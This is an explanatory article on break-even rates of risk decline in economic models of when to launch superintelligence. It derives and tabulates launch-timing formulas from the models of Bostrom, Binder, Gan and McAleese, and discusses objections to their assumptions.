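# Break-even rates of risk decline in models of when to launch superintelligence

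## What is a break-even rate of risk decline?

The break-even rate of risk decline is the yearly fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the benefits and harms of waiting one more year to launch superintelligence are equal. Superintelligence means an artificial intelligence that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system, but models of when to launch one assume that somebody could, and that launching it might kill everyone or might bring very large benefits, such as cures for most diseases. Safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, which is a reason to wait. But during the wait, people go on dying of things that the system might have cured, and some other disaster could strike first. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only when the risk falls faster than the break-even rate.

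Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice of when to launch superintelligence to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The patient's chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation concentrates a much larger risk into one afternoon and, if it succeeds, gives many more years of better health. If a more skilful surgeon may soon become available, the patient has a reason to postpone and has to decide for how long. Bostrom prefers this analogy to the common comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. The analogy leaves out that a launch risks everyone's lives, not just one patient's.

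Break-even rates are used to compare launching this year with launching next year. Whether to launch at all is a separate question. Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. If the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching now lengthens the average remaining life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%. On the same calculation, launching at 50% risk is better than never launching, but it would still be a terrible choice if one more year of work could cut the risk to 25%.

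### The rule, and an example

Write p for the catastrophe probability, the chance that a launch at a given moment kills everyone, and p′ for its value a year later. Write c for the share of the benefit of a successful launch that a year of waiting destroys. Launching now secures the whole benefit with probability 1 − p. Launching next year secures a fraction 1 − c of it with probability 1 − p′. Waiting is better when (1 − c)(1 − p′) is larger than 1 − p, which rearranges to

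p − p′ > c(1 − p′).

Waiting is better as long as the yearly fall in p exceeds the yearly loss from not having launched. The factor 1 − p′ appears because delay causes a loss only if the launch would have gone well.

Several losses can go into c. Some of the people who would have benefited die during the year, and something else may destroy humanity. A decision-maker who cares less about later years than earlier ones also discounts the benefit for arriving late. Strictly, c is the total of these losses minus the value of the year itself, which people still get to live.

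Suppose, with arbitrary round numbers, that a successful launch today is worth 1,000 units and a catastrophe nothing, that each year of waiting destroys 2% of the benefit, and that p stands at 20%. Safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year. Launching now is worth 0.80 × 1,000 = 800. Launching next year is worth 0.84 × 980 = 823, so the first year of waiting gains 23 units. It would have broken even had p fallen by only 1.6 percentage points, and p fell by 4. Repeating the calculation for later years gives this:

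| Years waited | p at that point | Expected value of launching then | Fall in p over the next year | Fall needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 800 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 16.0% | 823 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 12.8% | 837 | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 3 | 10.2% | 845 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 8.2% | 847 | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 6.6% | 845 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |

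The best time to launch is after four years, when the launch still has an 8.2% chance of killing everyone. Most of the gain from waiting comes early, and launching a year before or after the optimum loses only about two units. The last column rises slowly because delaying a safer launch gives up more value.

### Absolute and relative decline

The table shows the absolute decline in p, in percentage points a year. Relative decline is the same fall as a share of the current p. In the example, the relative decline stays at 20% a year while the absolute decline shrinks from 4 points to 1.3. A relative decline of 10% a year takes 5 points off a risk of 50% but only 0.1 points off a risk of 1%.

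People tend to describe safety progress in relative terms ("we can halve the risk every year"), but the loss from waiting is absolute. The relative decline needed to break even on a year of waiting therefore depends heavily on p. With the example's 2% yearly loss, it is about 2% when p is 50%, 8% when p is 20%, 18% when p is 10% and 39% when p is 5%. When p is 2%, a year of waiting would have to remove all the remaining risk just to break even. Below that, no amount of progress can make waiting a full year worthwhile, though waiting a few weeks might be if progress were very fast.

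Bostrom, like most of the modellers, assumes that the relative decline is constant, so p shrinks exponentially. The formulas use a continuous rate, r, which is larger than the yearly percentage because the decline compounds within the year. If the risk falls by a fraction g in a year, then r = −ln(1 − g). A fall of 10% a year gives an r of about 0.105, and a halving every year gives about 0.693.

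### Hazard rates, state risk and transition risk

The cost of waiting usually enters these models as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened. When the hazard is constant, the average time until the event is one divided by the rate, which is how Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a yearly death rate of 0.025.

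State risk is danger that builds up for as long as a situation lasts. Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, is danger incurred once, by moving out of the situation. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroid strikes as its example of state risk. The chance of a strike by 2030 is greater than the chance of one by 2029, so there is always some reason to end the exposure sooner. Transition risk gives no such reason to hurry, because its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Whether to postpone the transition depends on how the risk changes in the meantime. In most models of launch timing, p is a transition risk that shrinks with time, and ordinary mortality and the threat of other disasters are the state risks that people face while it shrinks.

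Gan's model complicates this division because a capable AI poses a risk in every month it exists, and each advance to a stronger AI adds a separate risk. Slowing development therefore leaves the risk from the advances unchanged and adds months of exposure. A pause stops the advances, but exposure to existing models continues. Waiting is worthwhile in his model when the protection that a month of safety research gives all later development outweighs the risk of pausing for that month. He equates this condition with the one in earlier timing models. The inequality has the same structure as the rule above, except that the harm from waiting now includes AI risk itself.

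### The risk bar

If the relative decline rate r stays constant, the yearly test comes down to a single number. The absolute fall in p is r × p a year and the loss from waiting is c × (1 − p), with c now also a continuous rate. The two are equal when

p* = c / (c + r).

This is the risk bar, the probability of catastrophe below which it is best to launch at once. In the example, c is 0.0202 and r is 0.223, so the bar is 8.3%, and p falls to it after 3.9 years, as in the table. The formula leaves out the value of life before the launch. Bostrom's bar includes it, so his bar is somewhat lower and approaches this formula as the benefit of success grows without limit.

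The risk level below which launching is better than waiting rises when safety progress slows. With a starting risk of 20% and a yearly loss of 2%, the best wait is 1.4 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, 2.8 years if it falls by 50%, 3.9 years if it falls by 20%, 2.1 years if it falls by 10%, and zero if it falls by 5%. The wait is short when progress is fast because the risk soon falls far enough, and short when progress is slow because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the yearly loss. At 5% a year, the threshold is 28%, which is already above the starting risk, so a launch that seems reckless can be the best option in such a model merely because another year would make it only slightly safer.

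A single break-even rate works as a test only if progress is steady. Suppose that p stayed at 20% for two years and then dropped to 5% in the third. A year-by-year test would favor launching immediately, because the first year of waiting would lower the expected value from 800 units to 784. Yet waiting all three years would raise it to 894. When progress is likely to come in bursts, one has to compare whole waiting periods.

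### Whose loss counts

The share of the benefit lost by waiting a year, c, depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count. Some of them die each year before a launch could help them, and they lose the whole benefit, so c is a few per cent a year. The impersonal view also counts possible future generations. A death before the launch is still a loss, but others will be there to benefit, so the main way to lose the benefit is for humanity to end from some other cause in the meantime. The yearly chance of that is probably far smaller. If c were 0.1% instead of 2%, and the risk fell by 10% a year, the bar in the simple formula would drop from 16% to just under 1%. It would drop because a year of waiting destroys a smaller share of the benefit. Adding trillions of future people to the benefit has no effect by itself, because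 the same benefit appears on both sides of the inequality.

### Where the question came from

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003 and online in 2009, argued that the reachable universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in developing the necessary technology forgoes an enormous good. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, should care more about the safety of technological development than about its pace. The rule above explains why. If the future would last a billion years and each year were worth the same, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of the future's value, and reducing the chance of catastrophe by a billionth would make up for it. This calculation ignores anything else that might destroy humanity during the delay. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*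 included such dangers by separating state risk from transition risk. According to the EA Forum, he appears to have originated the distinction, although some mentions of it are older than the book.

Formal models followed. The main ones of the 2020s are these, with the entries before 2026 as Bostrom describes them in his own survey of the field:

- 2020: Leopold Aschenbrenner joins economic growth to extinction risk, and argues that faster growth can shorten a dangerous period even if it raises the risk in the near term.
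- 2021: Damon Binder sets the accumulating risk of extinction from other causes against the one-off risk of a launch.
- 2024: Charles Jones has a planner choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Houlden, in the same year, extends the model to safety progress during a pause.
- 2026: Bostrom works out the best launch date for people now alive.
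- 2026: Gan has a regulator set the pace of development without knowing how productive safety research is.

### What the models simplify

Most of these models treat the launch as a single event. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single launch, only a series of advances and deployments that merge into the economy. He assumes one because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the same considerations to apply in messier cases. The models also assume that either everyone dies or nobody does. Bostrom notes that p could be read as the expected share of the population killed, and that a misaligned superintelligence might well leave some people alive, which would make a launch less harmful than the models imply.

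They also assume one decision-maker who can pick the date. Nobody is in that position, as Bostrom himself says, and trying to change the date could make the timing worse. Economists have modeled races between developers separately, from a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to several from 2026. Gan puts a fixed limit on how many months late development may run, to represent the lead that a country or company can give up, rather than modeling the rival as a player.

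The basic models treat p and its rate of decline as known. In one of Bostrom's extensions, the decision-maker instead starts with equal odds on seven possible values of p between 1% and 99% and learns from tests along the way. Gan leaves the productivity of safety research unknown and notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of research reduces the hazard.

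## How fast must risk fall if only people alive today count?

In Bostrom's surgery analogy for his model of when to launch superintelligence, the untreated disease corresponds to the ordinary death rate, the danger of the operation to the probability of catastrophe, and surgeons' improving skill to progress in safety.

In a working paper that began to circulate in February 2026, Bostrom disputes the case for a global ban on advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, aging and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day. Many readers objected that the paper's person-affecting view leaves out future generations. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one view implies, without arguing that it is correct.

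### Launching now or never

Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching uses two figures, 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. He gets the 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and rounding the result. He bases the 1,400 on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.05% to 0.08% a year. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at 0.07%, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. He considers this conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

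Launching now gives each person an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 until p reaches 97.1%. Write m0 for the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 0.025) and m1 for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.0007). The cut-off is then

1 − m1/m0.

The cut-off is high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is very large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left on average, the cut-off would be 33%.

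A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it leaves out how unequally the years might be distributed and counts a person's thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. He added that there may be reasons to regard killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes were identical.

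### Choosing a date

Bostrom then replaces the yes-or-no choice with a launch date, t years from now. Everyone has the death rate m0 until the launch and m1 after a successful one. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The catastrophe probability starts at p0 and shrinks at the constant relative rate r, so that p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt). The average number of years that people can expect to live is then

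E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t))/m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t))/m1.

The part before the plus sign is the years people live while they wait. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, the average person lives 4.7 of the next five years. The part after the plus sign is the value of the launch, which is the chance of still being alive on the launch date, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow a success.

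Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Launching today gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Launching after five years gives 875, because the risk has fallen to 30% and 88% of people are still alive. Launching after 15 years gives 876, because the risk is only 10% but almost a third of people have died. The best launch date is 9.4 years from now, which gives 910. These figures, and those below that are not in Bostrom's tables, are calculated from his formulas.

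The best date is the one at which waiting a little longer neither raises nor lowers E, so the next step is to take its derivative. Every term of the derivative contains e^(−m0 × t), the share of people still alive. Dividing by it leaves the yearly effect of further waiting on each survivor:

1 − m0 × (1 − p)/m1 + r × p/m1.

The 1 is the year of life that the survivor has during the wait. The middle term is the loss from ordinary deaths: a survivor has a chance m0 of dying within the year and so missing a launch worth (1 − p) × 1,400 years. The last term is the gain from safety work, which removes r × p of risk a year. Setting the sum to zero and multiplying by m1 gives

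r × p = m0 × (1 − p) − m1.

The left side is the yearly fall in the catastrophe probability. The right side is the break-even rate for people alive today. Solving the same equation for p gives the risk bar,

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

and the best delay is the time that the risk takes to shrink from p0 to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*).

In the example, r is 0.105 and the bar is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to the bar. If the starting risk is below the bar, t* is negative, so the best launch date is today.

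If the risk falls as expected, running the model again a year later gives the same launch date, even if people still have 40 years left on average. After one year in the example, the risk is 45% and the best remaining delay is 8.4 years instead of 9.4. If safety work stalled for that year but everyone still expected it to resume at the old pace, the best delay would still be 9.4 years and the launch would slip by a year.

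### The break-even rate at different levels of risk

The equation is easier to follow in years of life. If the risk is 20%, a launch gives a person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years on average. During a year of waiting, the person has a 2.5% chance of dying and missing the launch, an average loss of 28 years. The person also lives through the year itself, so the net loss is 27. Each percentage point of risk that safety work removes adds 1% of 1,400 years, or 14. A year of waiting therefore breaks even when the risk falls by 27/14, or about 1.9, percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk.

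| Catastrophe probability now | Net loss from a year's wait (years of life per person) | Break-even fall (points a year) | Break-even progress (relative fall over a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.7 | 2.40 | 91% |
| 5% | 32.3 | 2.30 | 37% |
| 10% | 30.5 | 2.18 | 20% |
| 20% | 27.0 | 1.93 | 9.2% |
| 50% | 16.5 | 1.18 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 6.0 | 0.43 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.06% |

The third column is the speed at which the risk must be falling at that moment, and the last column converts that speed into a yearly percentage. When the risk is 5%, for example, a fall of 2.3 percentage points a year is a continuous rate of 46%, which compounds to a 37% decline over the year.

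Cutting the risk by a tenth every year is therefore fast enough to justify waiting when the risk is 20%, but far too slow when it is 10%. The absolute requirement hardly changes between 1% and 20% but shrinks at higher risks, because a postponed launch would probably have failed anyway. It reaches zero at 97.1%, the cut-off from the now-or-never comparison. Above that, people can expect to live longer without any launch, so they lose nothing by waiting a year.

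### Checking the formula against Bostrom's table

Bostrom tabulates the best delay for seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, and seven rates of safety progress, from none to 99% a year. The formula reproduces 48 of the 49 entries after rounding. At 10% progress a year, for example, his best delay is 8.1 months for a starting risk of 20%, 9.4 years for 50% and 13.8 years for 80%. At 50% progress a year, it is 6.8 months for a starting risk of 5% and 2.6 years for 20%.

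Each column of his table switches from launching at once to waiting at the break-even progress in the last column above. At a starting risk of 20%, the break-even progress is 9.2% a year, and in his table launching at once is best at 1% progress while a short wait is best at 10%. At a starting risk of 1%, the break-even progress is 91% a year, so launching at once is still best at 90% progress, and a wait of 1.7 months becomes worthwhile only at 99%.

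The entry that does not fit is for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. Bostrom gives a delay of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%. The two delays cannot be equal, because the model launches when risk reaches 69% in both cases, and a risk of 95% that shrinks by 1% a year takes 17.1 years to fall to 80%. The right figure is therefore 14.3 + 17.1 = 31.4 years. His later tables, which add discounting, show a gap of 17.1 years between the two columns, so the 14.3 is probably a copying slip. A commenter who had programmed the model reported the same error and correction. Launching after 14.3 years would mean a risk of 82% instead of 69%, and a life expectancy of about 186 years instead of 218.

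An error of a year or two usually matters much less, and it matters least when the starting risk is close to the bar. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the best delay of 8.1 months raises the average life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,121, so launching immediately is nearly as good as waiting. The choice of date matters more when the starting risk is far above the bar. In the example with a 50% risk, waiting 9.4 years adds 210 years to the average life, and more than four-fifths of that gain comes from the first five years.

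### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The best delay depends on how far the risk has to fall before launch and how quickly it falls. When risk falls faster, it is worth waiting for a lower level of risk, but reaching any given level takes less time. The table shows the resulting delays for a starting risk of 50%.

| Safety progress a year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Average years of life |
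|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% | 700 |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% | 710 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| 7.5% | 9.6 years | 24% | 849 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1,330 |

If risk falls by 2% a year, which is slower than the break-even rate of 2.3%, people launch at once, at a risk of 50%. If it falls by 90% a year, they also launch early, within two years, but at a risk of 1%. The delay is longest when risk falls by about 7.5% a year.

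The rate of risk decline that gives the longest delay depends on the starting risk. If the starting risk is 20%, the longest delay is 3.3 years, which occurs when risk falls by about 25% a year. If the starting risk is 80%, the longest delay is 20 years, which occurs when risk falls by about 2.5% a year. Bostrom concludes that delays of more than a decade make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow, though not so slow that waiting is useless.

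### How many people die during a year of waiting?

The death rate of 2.5% a year affects the break-even rate more than any other input, and it is higher than the current rate. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of a population of about 8.2 billion. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year.

The difference arises because the model gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, which must be 2.5% a year from the start for the average remaining life to be 40 years. Most real deaths happen in old age, so the death rate among people alive today is low now and will rise as they age. Only the current death rate matters for the decision about the next year, because the derivative of E depends on how many people are dying at that moment.

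With 0.76% in place of 2.5%, the break-even rates are much lower:

| Catastrophe probability now | Break-even fall with a death rate of 2.5% (points a year) | Break-even fall with a death rate of 0.76% (points a year) | Break-even progress with a death rate of 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.30 | 0.65 | 12% |
| 20% | 1.93 | 0.53 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.1% |

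If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the correction lowers the risk below which launching today is best from about 19% to about 6%. It matters most for waits of a few years. Over several decades the death rate among people now alive would climb past 2.5%, so a model with realistic ages would count fewer deaths than Bostrom's in the early years of waiting and more in the later years. For a pause of a year or two, his break-even rates are too high by a factor of three or four for the average person, but too low for an 80-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is well above 2.5%.

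### Is the 1,400 years arbitrary?

Several commenters objected to the 1,400-year figure. One called it arbitrary and wrote that a million or a billion years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. He wanted to show that life expectancy rises even at quite high levels of AI risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite. He said his later models, which include discounting and diminishing returns to extra years, favor waiting in some cases that are not extreme, even if people could live for a billion years.

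The commenter is right about the now-or-never comparison, where a life expectancy of a billion years would push the cut-off to almost 100%, but wrong about timing, even in the simplest model. Life expectancy after a successful launch affects the break-even rate only through m1, which is one divided by that life expectancy. At 1,400 years, m1 is already so small that shrinking it further changes little. In the example with a risk of 50% and progress of 10%, raising life expectancy from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 9.1.

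Much lower figures would make a difference. Another commenter asked why everyone should expect to benefit, given how unequally new medicine spreads, and suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. The model adds up years of life regardless of who gets them, so the average is enough to test this objection. If a tenth of humanity lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, the average would be 176.

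| Average remaining life after success | Cut-off for launching now or never | Break-even fall at a risk of 5% (points a year) | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 0.71 | 0.33 | below zero |
| 176 years | 77% | 1.81 | 1.43 | 0.68 |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 2.30 | 1.93 | 1.18 |
| 1 billion years | almost 100% | 2.37 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Even if nine people in ten gained nothing, the break-even rate at a risk of 20% would fall only from 1.9 points a year to 1.4. If only a few thousand people benefited, the rate would fall below zero, and no launch with any real risk would be worthwhile for the average person. The argument for an early launch therefore depends on a successful launch adding several decades to the average life, but not on anyone living for 1,400 years.

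The model also assumes that the worst possible outcome is death. One commenter disagreed, because an AI that obeyed only a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad for each person as 1,400 good years are good, the now-or-never cut-off would fall from 97% to 49%, and the break-even rate at a risk of 20% from 1.9 percentage points a year to 0.7. Changing this assumption affects the timing far more than replacing 1,400 years with a billion.

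### What if people who die during the wait could be revived?

Almost all of the loss from waiting comes from people who die before superintelligence is launched. Several commenters asked why Bostrom had not considered preserving their brains, by freezing (cryonics) or chemical fixation, so that a later superintelligence could revive them. One commenter thought that if revival was likely to work, it would be absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk that was falling by 1% a year.

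The formula can include this possibility. If a share k of the people who die during the wait could later be revived, only the remaining deaths count as a loss, and the break-even rate at the start becomes

m0 × (1 − k) × (1 − p) − m1.

At a risk of 50%, progress must exceed 2.3% a year for waiting to be better if nobody can be revived, and about 1.1% if half of the dead can. In the commenter's example, where progress is 1% a year, waiting is better if k, the share of the dead who can be revived, exceeds about 54%. At the current death rate of 0.76%, waiting is better even without any revival, because progress then has to exceed only 0.6% a year.

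Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people alive today. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing preservation methods have worked for decades. But hardly anyone uses them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable, partly because people who enter suspension are cut off from everyone they know. As long as almost nobody signs up, k stays close to zero and the break-even rate barely changes, however good the technology is. A government planning a long pause could try to raise k by paying for preservation, which might cost far less than the years of life at stake are worth, but Bostrom does not discuss this.

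Bostrom expects people to accept longevity medicine more readily, though progress has been slow and the treatments may be too expensive to reach most of the world. He suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because fewer people would die during the whole wait than would die in ten years at present. Five years at the full death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it add up to 9.5 years' worth of deaths. If medicine alone brought mortality down to the level he expects from superintelligence, m0 would equal m1, and in the basic model any remaining risk would be a reason to keep waiting.

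A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it would greatly change the best date. Bostrom replied with further remarks on preservation and longevity medicine but acknowledged that he gave no numbers. His main tables are therefore biased toward early launch, because they ignore the chance that waiting will become less harmful to people alive today. The size of the bias depends on a forecast of such a breakthrough, which neither he nor the commenter supplied.

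Waiting would still be risky even if preserved people could be revived, because they need a functioning civilization to look after them. Bostrom pointed out that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could ruin the prospects of everyone now alive even if humanity eventually recovered. If preservation worked for everyone, but each year carried a 0.5% chance of a disaster that destroyed both the living and the preserved, the break-even rate at a risk of 20% would be about 0.3 percentage points a year, compared with 1.9 in the basic model. Bostrom wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, even the view that counts only existing people would favor developing AI much more slowly.

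## How fast must risk fall if future generations count too?

On the impersonal view, only the end of humanity destroys the benefit of a launch. Bostrom also planned to work out the best launch date on this view, but he left it for a later paper and told readers of the forum version that it might never get done. Damon Binder had already covered the simplest case in 2021.

### Binder's model

In Binder's model, humanity faces two dangers. Something other than the launch, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity with probability d each year. The launch itself kills everyone with probability p. If humanity survives both, it achieves everything it is capable of, and the only goal is to maximize the chance of that outcome. Binder assumes that this outcome is worth so much that life before the launch hardly matters, and he treats all good outcomes as equally good.

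If d is constant, the chance that humanity lasts until year t is e^(−dt), so the chance of a good ending is

W(t) = e^(−d × t) × (1 − p(t)).

During a further year of waiting, there is a chance d that a disaster wastes a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Over the same year, safety work lowers p. Waiting is better as long as

yearly fall in p > d × (1 − p).

This is the general break-even rule with background extinction as the only loss from waiting, so at a constant relative decline rate r the risk bar is

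p* = d/(d + r).

In Binder's example, the risk falls by 10% a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, which gives a bar for launching of about 1%. The other figures here are calculated from his formula and Bostrom's. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, the break-even rate is 0.1% × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points a year. Bostrom's base case for people alive today requires 1.93 points, about 24 times as much. In relative terms, a 20% risk has to fall by only 0.4% a year to make waiting worthwhile, compared with 9.2% in Bostrom's base case.

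The best delays differ just as sharply. These are the delays if the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Catastrophe probability now | Best delay if only people alive today count | Best delay if future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 7 months |
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years |

If risk starts at 20%, about three-quarters of the possible improvement comes in the first decade of waiting. An immediate launch gives an 80% chance of a good ending. Waiting ten years gives 92%, waiting 20 gives 95.6%, and the best wait of 29 years gives 96.2%. In Bostrom's base case, waiting ten years would lower the average remaining life of people now alive from 1,120 years to 1,023.

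Binder also shows that it is always best to launch eventually, however dangerous the system, as long as the background risk never shrinks toward zero. Without a launch, humanity is certain to die out sooner or later, so even a small chance of success is an improvement. The chance of success cannot rise above 100%, which limits how long a wait can be worthwhile. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the limit is 223 years for a starting risk of 20% and 693 years for a starting risk of 50%. This result depends on giving no value to life before the launch, and anyone who values those centuries of ordinary human life has a reason to wait longer.

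### Who has to survive until the launch?

If life after a successful launch is worth infinitely more than life now, and nobody discounts the future, Bostrom's risk bar for people alive today becomes m0/(m0 + r). This is Binder's formula with the yearly death rate of individuals, m0, in place of the yearly chance that humanity ends. The rates differ because a living person must survive until the launch to benefit, while future generations benefit as long as somebody survives. The death rate of 2.5% a year is 25 times Binder's background risk, but the ratio of the two break-even rates is 24 because Bostrom's base case gives some value to the year that people live through while they wait.

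Many decision-makers fall between a single person and the whole species. Binder points out that a government threatened by nuclear war cares about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's, and so will accept a riskier launch than humanity should. Suppose a government puts the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the government gains from launching once the risk is below 8.7%, but humanity would gain from waiting until it is down to 0.9%.

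With steady progress, Binder's formula does not support his conclusion that publishing a safety technique could make extinction more likely if it brings the risk below the government's bar but leaves it above humanity's. Suppose the risk is 12% and the technique would cut it to 8%. Without the technique, the government waits three years and launches when the risk has fallen to 8.7%. With it, the government launches at once at 8%, which is slightly safer for everyone. His conclusion holds if the three years would have lowered the risk in some other way, for example by giving rival countries time to agree on a treaty or a more careful developer time to take the lead.

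### What delay costs when nothing else can go wrong

Binder ignores the launch date, apart from the danger humanity faces before then. Bostrom's 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, explains why this is reasonable. It estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10^23 people even if they had ordinary biological bodies. Each second of delay in settling it therefore forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. But one percent of a billion-year future is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

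On that figure, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Binder's 0.08 points is 800,000 times larger, so practically all of the break-even rate on the impersonal view comes from other dangers to humanity. If those dangers add a background risk of 0.1% a year, lowering the launch risk from 20% to 19% justifies a delay of about 12 years rather than ten million. In Bostrom's base case, which counts only people alive today, the same reduction justifies a delay of about six months.

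The low threshold also requires that later lives count about as much as earlier ones. Bostrom allowed in 2003 for some discounting of the future, but the discount rates in his 2026 paper would be far too high to keep the threshold low. If an impersonal planner applied the lowest of them, 1.5% a year, each year of delay would reduce the value of everything after the launch by 1.5%. At a risk of 20%, the break-even rate would rise from 0.08 to 1.28 points a year, provided that life after the launch is vastly better than life now. Such a planner would be almost as impatient as one who counts only living people.

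### How likely is humanity to end for other reasons?

Without discounting, the break-even rate is proportional to d, so the answer depends on estimates of extinction risk from causes other than AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes his estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the risk per century at about 1 in 10,000 for natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and the same for natural pandemics. He gives about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. His estimates for new technology are much higher: about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for other dangers of human origin. McAleese combines these last three into a risk of about 8% per century.

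These are one philosopher's judgments, and they cover existential catastrophes in general, some of which would leave survivors. Spread evenly over a century, they imply the following thresholds:

| Dangers included | Yearly chance (d) | Break-even fall at a launch risk of 20% (points a year) | Risk bar if launch risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.0001% | 0.00008 | 0.001% |
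| The same, plus nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.003% | 0.003 | 0.03% |
| The same, plus engineered pandemics and other dangers of human origin | 0.09% | 0.07 | 0.9% |
| For comparison, a background risk of 1% a year | 1% | 0.80 | 8.7% |

Binder's 0.1% is close to Ord's total. Without the new technologies, the threshold would be about 30 times lower. It would match the 1.93 points required in Bostrom's base case only if the background risk were about 2.4% a year, which would give humanity a 9% chance of surviving a century without superintelligence. Even someone much more pessimistic than Ord would therefore get a lower threshold on the impersonal view than in Bostrom's base case.

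McAleese uses the estimates to ask whether delay would reduce the total risk. He guesses, with great uncertainty, that a year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) lowers AI risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50%. One point is about 300 times the yearly risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage, so if these were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could delay for 1,000 years without adding much risk. He is more cautious about new technologies, whose combined risk this century may be about as large as that of AI. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise.

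McAleese's condition compares the sizes of the risks, whereas the break-even rule compares the yearly fall in AI risk with the yearly chance of another disaster. An 8% chance of another disaster per century is only about 0.09% a year. If AI risk falls by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guesses, a year's delay removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds, even when AI and the other technologies are equally dangerous over the century. The size of the AI risk matters if safety work removes a constant share of what remains. If that share is 10% a year, a risk of 0.5% falls by only 0.05 points in a year, which is less than the other dangers add. McAleese's condition is then roughly right, but it gives a reason not to delay only when AI risk is already very small.

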